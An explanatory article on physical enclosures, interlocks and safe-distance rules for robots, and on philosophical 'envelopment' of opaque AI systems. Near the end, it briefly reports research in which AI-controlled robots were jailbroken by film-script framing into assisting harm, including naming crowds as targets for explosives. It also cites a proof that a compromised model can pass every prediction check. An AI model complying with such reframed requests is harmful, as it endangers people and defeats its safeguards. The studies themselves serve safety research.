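# Physical enclosures and operating areas as safety controls for robots and other autonomous systems

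## What it means to control a machine through its surroundings

Factories, mines and railways protect people from powerful machines largely by arranging the places where the machines work. A fence surrounds a welding robot, and opening its gate cuts the robot's power. Driverless trucks in a mine keep to a mapped area, which other vehicles may enter only under set conditions. These are environmental controls, meaning safety measures in a machine's surroundings, outside its decision-making. The practice is older than robotics, and engineers now also apply it to autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose some of their actions without a person directing each one.

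The main alternatives to controlling a machine through its surroundings are to build a different machine or to tell people how to behave around the existing one. All three approaches are relevant to the case of Robert Williams, usually described as the first person killed by a robot.

Williams was 25 and worked at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, where automatic transfer vehicles fetched parts from a tall storage rack. In January 1979 he went into the third level of the rack while the vehicles were still running, and one of them struck him from behind and crushed him. Accounts differ on the date and on why he was there. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), dated the death to 26 January and said he was investigating a malfunction. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* dates it a day earlier and says he was fetching a part because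 the machine was too slow.

His estate sued Litton Systems, which had designed and built the storage system. The complaint was mostly about the machine, alleging that Litton had designed it negligently and had failed to warn of foreseeable dangers. According to the museum, the family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to alert workers. The remedy for this would be a better vehicle, one that detects people or at least makes a noise they can hear.

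In the Michigan Supreme Court case *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), Litton argued that Ford had agreed to train its employees well and to let nobody into the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, a retelling from February 2026, adds that the plant had a tagging procedure for the robots that nobody had taught Williams.

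Neither court's judges describe a gate that would have stopped the vehicles as he went in. The right gate switches the vehicles off whenever someone enters, so stopping them doesn't depend on a person's memory and training, as it does with a lock-out that someone must remember to switch on.

A jury awarded the estate $10 million against Litton, which then settled for less without admitting negligence. The verdict does not establish that the machine was the right thing to fix, because Michigan's workers' compensation law shielded Ford from a suit for damages and made Litton the natural target. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, and lost in the Court of Appeals and again in the Supreme Court. The Michigan Court of Appeals remarked in a footnote that a maker has a duty not to sell a defective product, that an employer has a duty to supervise and instruct its workers, and that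 an employer's lapse does not excuse a negligent maker.

### Hazard, risk and residual risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a one-ton vehicle moving along a rack. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Engineers usually break the probability down into how much time people spend near the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and how likely a person is to get out of the way.

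The breakdown is useful because the measures that might have prevented Williams's death act on different parts of it. A lighter, slower vehicle would have lowered the severity and given him time to move. A warning noise would have improved only his chance of escape. A gate would have worked entirely by keeping him away from the vehicle while it moved, without changing its weight or speed.

A fence does not remove the hazard behind it, so there is still some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. A gate switch can fail, someone can climb over the fence, and workers have died inside fences that their employers installed to keep them out.

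Risk depends on the site because exposure does. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter for inspectors of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), calls for a separate risk assessment of each installation, even where the equipment in one plant is identical. One robot may stand next to a wall, where it could trap someone, while an identical one stands next to a walkway. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a humanoid robot that helps care for people in a retirement home. A factory might use a physically identical machine, but the hazards and sensible precautions would be different.

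### The order of measures

In machine safety, protective measures follow a fixed order. The first is safer design, which removes or reduces the hazard. Next are safeguards, which include guards, such as fences, that physically keep people away from a hazard, and devices that stop the machine when somebody comes near. Information and training come last and deal with the remaining risk.

General workplace safety has its own five-level ranking, the hierarchy of controls. OSHA compares it with the ranking for robots and notes that current robot standards do not use the older name. The two rankings match roughly as follows.

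| Order in machine safety | Nearest levels in the hierarchy of controls | What it would have meant at the Ford rack |
|---|---|---|
| Safer design | Elimination; substitution | No vehicles, or vehicles too light and slow to crush a person |
| Safeguards | Engineering controls | A fence, and a gate that stops the vehicles |
| Information and training | Administrative controls; personal protective equipment | Lessons for Williams, and a rule about the lock-out |

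The machine-safety version also assigns responsibility, placing the requirements mainly on the manufacturer and on the integrator, the firm that builds a robot into a working installation. The employer acts last, using procedures, supervision, permits to work, training and protective gear.

The higher a measure ranks, the less it depends on the person in danger. A machine too weak to hurt anyone is safe even for a visitor who does not know it is there, and a fence protects even a distracted worker. Training protects only the people who received it, and only while they remember it and are not in a hurry. OSHA lists time pressure among the sources of robot hazards. It also names over-familiarity as the most common problem in human error around robots, because people who know an installation well put themselves in dangerous positions while programming or repairing it. More training would not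 obviously fix this, since these people have often had the most.

This order is not absolute. OSHA accepts, for example, that protective gear can be the best answer to a thermal hazard. Safer design can often reduce the danger only so far. As Hackaday points out, eliminating the robot means giving its work back to people, and an arm that can swing a heavy casting across a room can also kill someone. Safeguards then have to provide much of the protection.

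The boundary between the levels is also a little unclear. Hackaday treats sensors that detect an intruder as a way of making the robot safer, one level above the fence, while OSHA groups light curtains, pressure mats and scanners with fences, as ways of keeping people and robots apart. OSHA's grouping is better, because a light curtain at the edge of the robot's area serves the same purpose as a fence and doesn't make the arm itself any less dangerous.

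A New Zealand court applied the same order of priorities in a sentencing reported in May 2026. Maurice Dooling, aged 47, died in April 2022 after becoming entangled in an industrial waste shredder at M E Jukes and Son, a transport and recycling company in Gisborne. *Preventable death triggers call for action on industrial machine safety* (2026), by the national regulator WorkSafe New Zealand, reports the court's finding that the company should have installed a perimeter guard with an interlocked gate, which shuts the machine down when somebody opens it. The guard would have cost under NZ$20,000. Judge Warren Cathcart called the failure to install it "a serious and elementary breach", fined the company NZ$420,000 and ordered reparations of NZ$140,000. He also found that this simple measure could have saved Dooling's life, according to the 1News report *Gisborne worker killed by shredder 'failed'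 by company* (2026).

The price mattered because the charge concerned a duty to protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and it is hard to call a cheap, well-known device impracticable. The regulator concluded more broadly that businesses "cannot rely on training and procedures alone". It also called the case a watershed, which is a strong claim to base on one district court sentence. Giving physical guards priority over training is conventional.

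The shredder was not autonomous, so the case is not evidence about how to govern a machine that makes decisions. But the argument for the guard was that a worker could reach dangerous parts while they were running, regardless of how the shredder determined its next movement. That can be just as true of an autonomous machine.

### An ordinary robot cell

A plant that machines iron castings might keep a robot arm inside a steel mesh fence. The arm stands on a pedestal and has a gripper at its end. A conveyor brings castings in through an opening in the fence. The arm lifts each one into a cutting machine, then sets it on a second conveyor, which carries it out. The fence has one gate, fitted with an interlock, a device that stops the arm or prevents it from starting while the gate is open. The start button, reset and display are outside the fence.

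Normally, nobody enters the fenced area around the robot arm. When a casting jams, the operator stops the arm, opens the gate, clears the jam, leaves, shuts the gate and restarts the arm from the panel. The floor inside the fence is part of the safeguarded space, which is the area around the machine that its safeguards protect.

People loosely use "the robot" for three things that are worth distinguishing. The robot is the arm with its controller, and a manufacturer can sell the same model to a bakery or a foundry. The robot application is the robot set up for a particular use, including its gripper, its program and the parts it handles, such as castings. The robot cell is the application together with the safeguards that protect people from it. Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the international group responsible for the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, makes these distinctions in *Safer,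 Clearer, and More Explicit*, an interview with the robot maker Universal Robots.

The wording is fairly new. *Warning! Explicit Content*, a trade-press version of the same account in Machine Design, reports that the 2011 edition covers robot systems with their grippers or tools but only implies the workpieces, the intended use and the safeguarding. The 2025 edition separates application from cell. The glossary in an OSHA manual that relies on the older edition still counts the safeguards as part of the application, so an American inspector who writes "application" may mean what the new standard calls a cell.

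A cell need not have a fence. On the Universal Robots website, Nelson Shea lists light curtains, scanners and the robot's own safety functions as other ways to protect people. The company sells arms for work alongside people, so it has a reason to call fences optional, but the ISO standard supports her. The contents of *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) list guards and sensing equipment under separate headings within safeguards, and design and layout each have a clause. If a cell relies only on limits to the arm's force and speed, its safety lies in the machine, and it has little or no environmental control. The casting cell is the opposite case, because its arm is dangerous and unmodified, and the layout of the room protects people.

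The standard excludes places open to the public (ISO, 2025), so it covers the casting cell but not a delivery robot on a pavement. Designers of factory safeguards can assume that the people nearby are workers, whom an employer can train and supervise.

### What the fence acts on

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a repeating cycle of four stages. The system senses its environment, builds a more abstract picture of its surroundings from the readings, decides on a course of action, and then acts, which changes the environment it senses next.

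The fence around the casting cell plays no part in this cycle. The arm has no sensor that detects the mesh and would swing along the same path without it. The fence keeps people out of that path. The interlock does act on the machine, but only at the last stage, where it stops the motion regardless of what the controller has commanded. Other measures in the surroundings limit the damage after something has gone wrong. Strong enough mesh will catch a casting that slips from the gripper at speed, and padding on a sharp corner softens a collision.

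An environmental control therefore limits contact and consequences without changing the quality of the machine's decisions. The protection stays with the room, so if a plant moves the arm to an open floor, the full hazard moves with it. The fence also protects only against harm that has to cross it. If the arm seats a casting crookedly and the cutter ruins it, the defective part still leaves on the conveyor, through an opening meant for parts.

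Changing a machine's surroundings can also change its decisions, if the machine responds to them. A mobile robot that steers round obstacles will treat a new barrier as another obstacle and plan a different route, even though nobody has changed its software. Both kinds of control can exist in one system. McDermid and colleagues cite the Docklands Light Railway in London, whose trains run automatically and which they count among systems with good safety records. Its physical controls keep people off the tracks without any response from the train, while its signals work only because the train obeys them.

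Sensors that detect people are hard to classify. OSHA describes installations in which the robot stops when it detects a worker, and others in which it slows down or moves away as the worker comes closer. A floor scanner that halts the arm is still an environmental control, because the halt overrides the arm's program. If the program instead uses the scanner's reading to choose a different path, the worker's safety depends on that choice.

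A machine can also respond in a way that nobody wanted. In one accident OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signaled the robot to resume its program, and the robot struck him.

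## The envelope: accepting a machine whose decisions cannot be explained

The mesh around the casting cell protects people even if nobody knows why the arm moves as it does. Some philosophers of technology draw on this property of fences to suggest that controlling the conditions in which a machine works may let people use it safely even if they cannot explain its decisions. They call those conditions the envelope, a term from robotics.

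The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, defines a robot's envelope as the three-dimensional space that the robot can reach. The length and joints of the casting arm determine its envelope, which would stay the same if the plant took down the fence. The safeguarded space, by contrast, depends on where the plant puts the fence.

Writers often use "work envelope" for both the space a robot can reach and the area people must stay out of. Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, quote an industry glossary that defines the work envelope by the reach of the robot's hand or tool. They then describe work envelopes as striped areas of factory floor that nobody else enters. The stripes are a rule for people, who can walk across them.

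### Why dishwashers work

Floridi turned the noun "envelope" into a verb. To envelop a machine is to build surroundings that fit its limited abilities. His main example, in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019), is washing dishes. Manufacturers built a waterproof box with a door rather than a humanoid like C-3PO from Star Wars that would stand at the sink and scrub. The machine inside the box needs very little skill. Nike did something similar in 2016 with a self-lacing shoe. A motor in the shoe tightens a system of cables, so no robot has to tie the laces.

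Floridi explains these successes by separating complexity from difficulty. A task is complex if it takes many computational steps or much memory, and difficult if it takes much skill, such as dexterity. Tying a shoelace, for example, is simple but difficult. Machines are good at complex tasks but bad at difficult ones, so it is worth changing the surroundings to make a difficult task easy, even if the machine then has to do more computing.

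Asatiani and colleagues make a similar point using the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety. Roughly, a controller needs enough different responses to match the situations it faces. An engineer can satisfy the principle by giving the robot more responses or by removing situations. A fence removes situations, since the arm needs no response to people if nobody is inside.

These points concern whether a machine works, which does not settle whether anyone should use it. Floridi also treats ability and enveloping as substitutes, so a more sophisticated machine needs less help from its surroundings. In 2019 he found it plausible that an airport shuttle could drive itself, because an airport is tightly controlled. He did not expect the same of his village's school bus, which has to cope with snow and lost signals. He also doubted that the future lay with household humanoids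 such as TEO, an 80 kg robot that a team in Madrid had shown ironing shirts. TEO needed somebody to put each shirt on the board first, and Floridi thought box-shaped ironing machines were more likely to succeed.

### A condition of acceptable use

Scott Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, used Floridi's term to make a different claim, that an envelope describes the conditions under which people should accept a machine. Greater ability does not substitute for meeting those conditions. A car that drives better than last year's model may still be unacceptable if nobody can tell where and when it will fail.

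Robbins starts from the premise that nobody can give the specific reasons for a particular decision by a machine-learning system. Much work in AI ethics tries to make such systems explainable, but Robbins thinks people should first ask which decisions an opaque system may make at all. For example, if software classifies photographs of moles as malignant or harmless better than dermatologists do, he sees no problem if its decisions cannot be explained. Forcing it to follow reasons that people can articulate might make it worse.

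In place of an explanation, he wants people to know five things about a machine:

- The training data are the examples from which it learned. Mole classifiers that learned mostly from fair skin do poorly on darker skin, and a clinic needs to know that before using one.
- The inputs are what its sensors and data feeds deliver, taken in combination. The mole classifier receives one photograph, whereas a driverless car combines many sensors in endlessly varying ways.
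- The function is what the machine is for. Without a defined function, nobody can test whether it works.
- The outputs are all the things it can do, wanted or not. A car's function is to get from one place to another, but its outputs include every swerve and, if the engine allows it, driving at 200 mph.
- The boundaries are the situations it can encounter. Walls may set them for a robot, and the permitted kinds of data may set them for a program.

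People do not always need all five. Robbins imagines a machine about which people know only that it has rotating blades and swinging hammers. It could still fight other robots in the protected arena of the television show Robot Wars, since people can tell from what it can do alone that it needs a strong enclosure.

His envelope therefore includes more than a fence. Boundaries and some limits on inputs are part of the machine's surroundings, but a limit on outputs usually changes the machine itself. Such a limit would count as safer design in the order of measures used in machine safety.

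### Four machines

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, receives a board position and returns a legal move. Robbins points out that it would still return a legal move if someone fed it live security-camera footage from all over the world. It would probably play worse, but it could do no harm. Its safety comes entirely from its narrow range of outputs, not from its surroundings.

The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, works within one floor of a home, which its owner can check for likely problems beforehand. Robbins contrasts it with an imagined robot that guides blind people outdoors, where nobody could list the situations it might encounter. The contrast is fair, but the owner's inspection is a weak safeguard, because someone has to remember to do it and the floor can change a minute later. Robot vacuums rarely hurt anyone, mainly because they are small and slow, and few people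 would rely on a quick look around the room if the machine weighed a ton.

Robbins writes that a machine that can fire bullets may be acceptable if its only input is a user's command to shoot and its boundaries are a bulletproof room. The walls protect everyone outside, whatever the machine does, but anyone inside depends on the machine firing only on command and on the user giving the command at the right time. Similarly, the mesh around the casting cell does not protect somebody who has to go in.

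Robbins's example of a machine without an envelope is the driverless car. Its inputs are whatever may happen on almost any road, and its outputs can kill people. Enveloping it properly would mean fitting roads and signs with transmitters, removing pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and preventing the cars from leaving the prepared zone. Robbins wrote after separate crashes in 2018 killed a passenger and a pedestrian. He concluded that if such an envelope is too difficult to build, it is unethical to put the cars on the road.

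### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning behind these verdicts runs roughly as follows.

1. Some opaque machines are valuable, partly because they do not work through reasons that people can put into words.
2. People who know the five things about a machine can tell when it might do harm, without knowing how it decides.
3. With this knowledge they can confine it to conditions where the remaining risk is acceptable.
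4. If a machine has no envelope, either people know too little to design one, or they know what it would take and find it too costly or impractical.
5. Regulators, users and bystanders should accept neither situation.

So people should accept an opaque machine only inside an envelope. Robbins does not claim that an envelope is enough. A well-enveloped machine might have an evil purpose, such as creating a superbug, or might do its job badly. It might also harm society, as guns do even though people understand how they work.

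The claim about opacity has held up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often cannot trace how an input to a general-purpose model leads to a specific output, and the techniques for examining a model's internals can mislead. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) offers a proof that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex operating environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation to the system's behavior. Partial explanations are still possible, and the paper recommends explaining the behavior that matters for the application.

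Opacity is also sometimes a choice. Asatiani and colleagues favor envelopment, but they warn organizations not to accept a black box before searching seriously for an accurate model that people can interpret. They think such models may exist in many more fields than people now recognize. If they are right, the benefits of opaque machines are a weaker reason to accept them, because in some cases an interpretable model could provide similar benefits.

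Robbins himself raises a case that poses a harder problem for the argument. He says that a person refused a loan deserves an explanation, so an opaque algorithm should not make the decision. Yet a bank could know all five things about its loan model at least as well as a hospital knows them about a mole classifier. The output is yes or no, and the application form sets the boundaries. The loan differs because the applicant is entitled to reasons, which no envelope can provide. Envelopment can therefore settle questions of harm but not of justification. This matters little for a robot arm, since a worker outside the fence wants to avoid being hit and has no particular claim to an explanation of each movement.

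In the preprint *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove that a reliable model and a compromised one can get identical results on every check of their predictions. These checks include accuracy, calibration (whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and coverage (whether its predicted ranges contain the truth as often as they should). After deployment, the two models can behave quite differently. To detect the difference, someone has to examine how the model decides, which Robbins hoped to avoid.

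The damage depends on what the envelope relies on. A compromised Go program would still make legal moves, and a compromised gun's bullets would still hit a bulletproof wall. The mole classifier has no such limit. A wrong "harmless" can send a patient home with cancer, and the case for using the classifier rests on its record. The theorem of Shakhovska and colleagues implies that this record could be excellent even if the classifier is unsound. Outside knowledge is enough when the envelope limits what can happen, but much weaker when people have to predict what the machine will do.

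The dilemma in the fourth premise is too simple, because envelopes come in degrees. Robbins illustrates ignorance with an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled home assistant, that in 2018 mistook a couple's private conversation for a series of commands, recorded it and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Robbins complains that neither customers nor Amazon understand which combinations of sounds have such effects. But a maker could prevent this particular harm by removing the ability to send recordings, even if nobody understood the sounds any better.

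Where a full envelope costs too much, the alternative matters. Robbins mentions Elon Musk's charge that opponents of self-driving cars are "killing people", the thought being that the cars will eventually save lives. He replies that envelopment leaves plenty of room for other useful AI, which is true and does not answer Musk. Elsewhere he makes just the kind of comparison that Musk wants. He accepts software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, partly because a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than a call without the software. (This assumes that call handlers do not come to rely on it.)

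His discussion of a robot that sorts hospital patients by urgency contains a better reply. Robbins grants that the robot might do less harm than human staff, but says that confirming this is nearly impossible, especially before anyone uses it. That objection weakens as experience accumulates. The fourth premise leaves out a middle course, in which an operator gathers such experience by keeping driverless cars to a limited, mapped area without clearing it of people.

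### Envelopes made of people and procedures

Asatiani and colleagues studied eight machine-learning projects at the Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 employees that registers companies and checks their accounts. They interviewed staff from August 2018 to October 2020. The researchers recognized the envelope pattern while analyzing the interviews; the agency had not set out to apply the philosophers' idea.

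One of the agency's models checked whether documents were signed. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, the model classified the picture as a signed document. Staff then added a filter that rejects anything other than an image of a paper document. The filter is a boundary in Robbins's sense, but nobody had thought to add it before the test.

The agency also refused to let models keep learning from incoming data. Staff retrained them at intervals, with help from the case workers who used the results. Case workers could adjust a model's thresholds or "mute" it when its output was useless. A person made the final decision for every customer-facing model. An official who told a company that its document was unsigned could say that he had looked at it himself, so it did not matter how the model worked.

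Asatiani and colleagues call this sociotechnical envelopment, because people have to create the boundaries, watch them and renegotiate them. Penttinen, in *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety*, describes it as shifting attention from the model to the system around it. Asatiani, Hakkarainen and colleagues (2024), in *Security by envelopment*, have since applied the idea to programs that automate routine clerical tasks and may handle sensitive data. Rinta-Kahila et al. (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, use three case studies to examine how organizations close the gaps in knowledge between an opaque model, its users and the reality it is supposed to represent.

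The Danish study shows that an organization can run opaque models in this way. It is weaker evidence that the method prevents harm, because it covers one public agency and rests mainly on interviews and observation. The agency partly funded one of the researchers, a doctoral student, and the team could not examine long-term effects. The researchers also found no equivalent of a limit on function, probably because the law already fixed what the agency could use its models for.

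The human check would not transfer easily to a robot. An official can easily verify the signature on a document, which stays the same during the check, but nobody can review each movement of a robot arm before it happens. A person who watches the arm with a hand near the stop button relies on attention, which ranks below a physical guard in the order of machine safety measures.

### A machine that makes up its plan as it goes

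Robbins knew that his conditions would rule out artificial general intelligence. A general machine would perform many tasks, accept unlimited inputs and produce varied outputs, so nobody could specify it in advance. He thought this did not matter because such machines were "not even on the horizon". He compared debating them to debating the ethics of eating unicorn meat, and noted that robots had only just learned to open a door.

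The comparison is now out of date, at least for robots. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026), an opinion piece republished by the Oxford Martin School, describes machines now moving into hospitals and homes. They run on foundation models, the broadly trained AI models that also power chatbots. When someone tells such a robot to clean up a spill in the kitchen, it interprets the room, works out what the person wants and makes a plan. It may be far worse than a person at most tasks, but its inputs and tasks are open-ended, which is what put general machines outside the argument. Barez doesn't say how many are in use, but even a few make the excluded case relevant again. By Robbins's standard, they are unacceptable unless someone limits what they can do or where they can do it.

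Barez believes that no cage can be built for "a machine whose behaviour emerges in real time". Industrial safety standards, he writes, assumed that engineers could map the path of a robot arm and then put a cage or a laser tripwire around it. As evidence for his concern, he cites experiments in which he and colleagues in the United States gave text prompts to several AI-controlled robots. The robots refused a plain command to hit a person. When the researchers presented their request as dialogue for a film script, the robots stopped refusing, and a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

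The objection is wrong for a fixed arm. A fence around everything the casting arm can reach works whatever path the arm takes. If the plant replaced the arm's program with a foundation model, nobody could predict the next movement, but the arm would still stay inside the same volume. Unpredictability is a reason to enclose the arm's whole reach instead of its expected path. The film-script experiment also supports using a fence, since it shows how little protection a model's own refusals give, and a steel fence works regardless of how the model is prompted.

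The reply is weaker for a robot that walks, because the area it can reach moves with it, so the enclosure has to be a room. A robot that can open the door raises the separate problem of machines that act on their own enclosures.

Barez himself ends close to this position. He wants safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Such a zone encloses the person instead of the robot and, unlike a fence, moves, so some device has to detect where the person is. His opening example also depends on controlled surroundings. A humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record, but it ran on a pre-mapped course, in its own lane and with a support crew behind it.

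The objection is much stronger once the robot has to work among people. Barez gives the example of pouring from a kettle. The movement is the same whether the boiling water goes into a mug or over a child's hand, so a limit on where the arm can go may permit both. In the casting cell, a person within reach of the moving arm means something has gone wrong, but a robot that helps people out of bed has to touch them. A zone that kept its arms away from them would stop it doing the job.

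Limits on outputs can still help. A care home could use a weak, slow robot and forbid it to carry hot liquids, though this would make it less useful. A no-entry zone could protect a patient's face while the robot supports her arm. But the remaining tasks depend on the robot recognizing what is in front of it and acting sensibly, and the enclosure offers little help with either.

Roads are less predictable than a factory but more predictable than a bedroom. Barez contrasts the kitchen with the highly structured and mapped world of self-driving cars, which Robbins used as his example of machines with no envelope. Traffic law and maps make a street easier to predict than a kitchen, but a child can still run into the street.

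### Who adapts to whom

Another way to bring a robot into a home or a street is to make the place more like a factory. In 2011, Floridi was already worried that technologies might shape people's surroundings in this way and then force people to adjust, because adjusting is the best or only way to make things work. He raises the same issue about sensors, networks and automated markets in a conference abstract, *Enveloping the World*.

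Floridi does not want to stop the process, but he wants people to reject the worst distortions and knowingly tolerate others, especially where little is at stake or a better design is on its way. He also wants designers to anticipate how people will have to adapt to their machines, so that they can lower what he calls the "anthropological costs". These are small for a dishwasher, whose owner chose to buy it and only has to load the racks and wash a few delicate things by hand.

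Robbins considers how enveloping affects people who did not choose it. If governments spend their road budgets on machine-readable roads, drivers who cannot afford a driverless car may be left with crumbling roads. If machines come to rely on sensors implanted in people, they will not detect anyone who refuses the implant. The implant example is speculative, but it also raises a safety problem. A robot that finds people by their tags is most dangerous to a person without a tag, and the danger is greater if everyone else has come to trust the robot.

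Neither philosopher offers a way to measure these burdens, so they cannot say when an envelope is too burdensome. Who bears the burdens also depends on where the envelope is. A casting plant pays for its own fence and gives up some of its own floor, while closing a street to pedestrians might prevent collisions just as effectively but would make the people who used to walk there lose their route. Robbins therefore wants society to work out what envelope a machine needs before introducing it, while people can still decide that the envelope is not worth having.

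## Fences, interlocked gates and safe distances

For the casting arm, the simplest envelope is a fence with an interlocked gate. A plant can also mark the edge of the safeguarded space with a sensor, such as a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) or a laser scanner that monitors an area of floor. Neither sensor physically blocks people, so the plant has to leave enough distance between the edge and the arm for the arm to stop before a person can reach it. A short formula gives that distance and shows why replacing a fence with a sensor can make a cell larger.

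### How a fenced cell works

Fence design starts with how far the robot's arm can reach. OSHA calls the arm's full reach, including its gripper and load, the maximum space. The operating space is the part that the program uses. The restricted space is between the two in size, and it ends where the arm comes to rest after a limiting device, such as a mechanical stop, halts it. Limiting devices work independently of the program.

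The casting plant can save floor area by fencing the restricted space instead of the maximum space, provided the stops can hold the arm. Fencing only the operating space would be a mistake, because one program can call another that moves the arm faster or to a different place, and a fault can send the arm outside the path of any program.

The fence must also keep out hands. Someone outside can lean over a low fence or reach through a wide mesh, so a taller fence with finer mesh can stand closer to the robot arm. SIST's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the Slovenian edition of the ISO 13855 standard on positioning safeguards, lists a separate standard, ISO 13857, for how far people can reach with their arms and legs.

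These distances also depend on where the person stands, since a step or a machine frame beside the fence extends their reach. The same problem arises with sensors, and the latest edition of ISO 13855 has a table for deciding which surface to measure from, according to Markus Erdorf, a safety consultant at the sensor maker Leuze (*New guidelines for safer sensor positioning*, Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025).

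The conveyors need openings, and a person might fit through one made for castings. One solution is a light curtain across the opening that switches off briefly whenever a casting passes, which engineers call muting. A muted curtain can't detect a person either, so the designer has to make sure that only a casting can get through during that time.

An interlocked gate sends a stop signal when it opens. The robot arm takes time to brake, so if the gate is too close, a quick worker could reach the arm while it is still moving. The plant can move the gate further away or add guard locking, which holds the gate shut until the arm has stopped. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 added requirements for interlocked guards, with separate clauses for gates with and without guard locking.

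Shutting the gate should not restart the robot arm. The operator should restart it from the panel outside after checking that the cell is empty. This works only if the operator can see the whole cell and nobody inside can reach the reset button. Erdorf says that the old rule only required the button to be out of reach from the danger zone, whereas designers now have to calculate the distance. He thinks this may end arguments about what counts as out of reach. However far away the button is, a colleague outside could still press it too soon.

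Repairs therefore need lockout, in which the worker cuts off the machine's energy and locks the switch so that nobody else can restore it. An arm that has stopped may still have power, and OSHA warns that springs, capacitors and pressurized cylinders can hold energy even when the power is off. In one accident in OSHA's manual, a worker accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. Lockout would have prevented this, but OSHA lists other possible causes. Turning on the power should not by itself have moved the robot, and the switch may have been too easy to reach. Those two faults are worth fixing as well, because lockout depends on the person at risk doing it every time.

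Some work, such as teaching the arm a new path, has to be done inside the fence with the power on. Because the fence can't protect the programmer there, the robot in manual mode may move at no more than 250 mm per second, and only while the programmer holds a switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the programmer lets go of the switch or squeezes it harder, so it stops both when someone drops the control and when someone clenches it in fright. At the top permitted speed the arm moves 125 mm in half a second, so an alert person usually has a chance to move away. During this work, safety depends on the machine and the programmer, and the enclosure contributes little beyond enough room to step back.

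### The distance rule

A person who walks through a light curtain keeps walking while the arm brakes. If *T* is the time from detection to standstill and *K* is the person's speed, they cover a distance of *K* × *T* before the arm stops. They may also have put a hand some way past the curtain before it detected them, so the designer adds an allowance, *C*, for reach. The minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard is then

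*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

If a person walks at 1,600 mm per second and the robot takes half a second to stop, the person covers 800 mm before it stops. With another 850 mm allowed for the person's reach, the light curtain has to stand at least 1,650 mm from the hazard.

If the brakes wear until stopping takes 0.8 seconds, the walking distance grows to 1,280 mm and the required total to 2,130 mm. The curtain is then 480 mm too close, even though it still works and nobody has moved it. In the worst case, a person who walks straight in could touch the arm 0.3 seconds before it stops.

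The stopping time is therefore worth measuring more than once. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, divides it into the response time of the safety controls, the time the machine takes to stop, and a tolerance. Anyone who measures the total instead should use the longest of ten measurements. OSHA wants employers to recheck the stopping performance and the distances periodically after installation.

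### What the current standard uses

The formula above uses the symbols of the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. The third edition appeared on 21 November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with a standards specialist at another sensor maker. In the new edition the formula is

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

The reaching distance *D*<sub>DS</sub> replaces *C* and is the farthest a person can reach over, through or under the sensor's field. The supplement *Z* accounts for factors such as measurement error, misleading reflections and the weakening brakes of a moving vehicle. The 1,650 mm example sets *Z* to zero, so that distance is slightly too short for any sensor that needs a supplement.

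Pilz gives approach speeds of 2,000 mm per second for a hand or arm and 1,600 mm per second for a walking person. Designers first calculate the safe distance using the higher speed. If the result is above 500 mm, they may recalculate using the lower speed, but the new distance must be at least 500 mm.

The 850 mm allowance is right only for some vertical fields. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers, gives examples for three sensors that differ in the smallest object they can reliably detect. Each example assumes walking speed, a 0.3-second stopping time and a 50 mm error in locating the person. The supplement also includes the size of the smallest detectable object.

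| Smallest object detected | Allowance for reaching through | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm | 1,450 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 1,580 mm |

Most of the difference is between the first two rows. A sensor that detects a 55 mm object will normally detect an upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can get through undetected. A 70 mm sensor might miss the whole arm, so paying for one instead of the coarsest sensor saves only 130 mm of distance.

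A scanner whose field lies flat near the floor needs an even larger allowance, because it detects only legs and a person can lean over the field. Leuze's calculation guide, *Parallel approach*, uses a fixed 1,200 mm for this case. With a half-second stop, the scanner needs a total distance of 2,000 mm, compared with 1,650 mm for the curtain in the example. With the worn brakes, it needs 2,480 mm.

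### Do people move as the formula expects?

DGUV notes that the standard speeds of 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 mm per second for hand movements rest partly on old studies, mainly of people feeding machines such as presses. Its research institute checked them by having twenty people do assembly work at a real turntable beside a virtual robot, and the results supported both figures. This is reassuring for routine work, but the study was small, and it is much weaker evidence of how fast someone would move when hurrying to clear a jam beside a real arm.

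A fence would stop a person at any speed, but relying on distance alone has an obvious weakness when people run. The previous edition, ISO (2010), excluded running, jumping and falling from its scope. At 4 m per second, a fairly ordinary run, a person covers 2 m during a half-second stop and could cross the 1,650 mm gap before the arm stood still.

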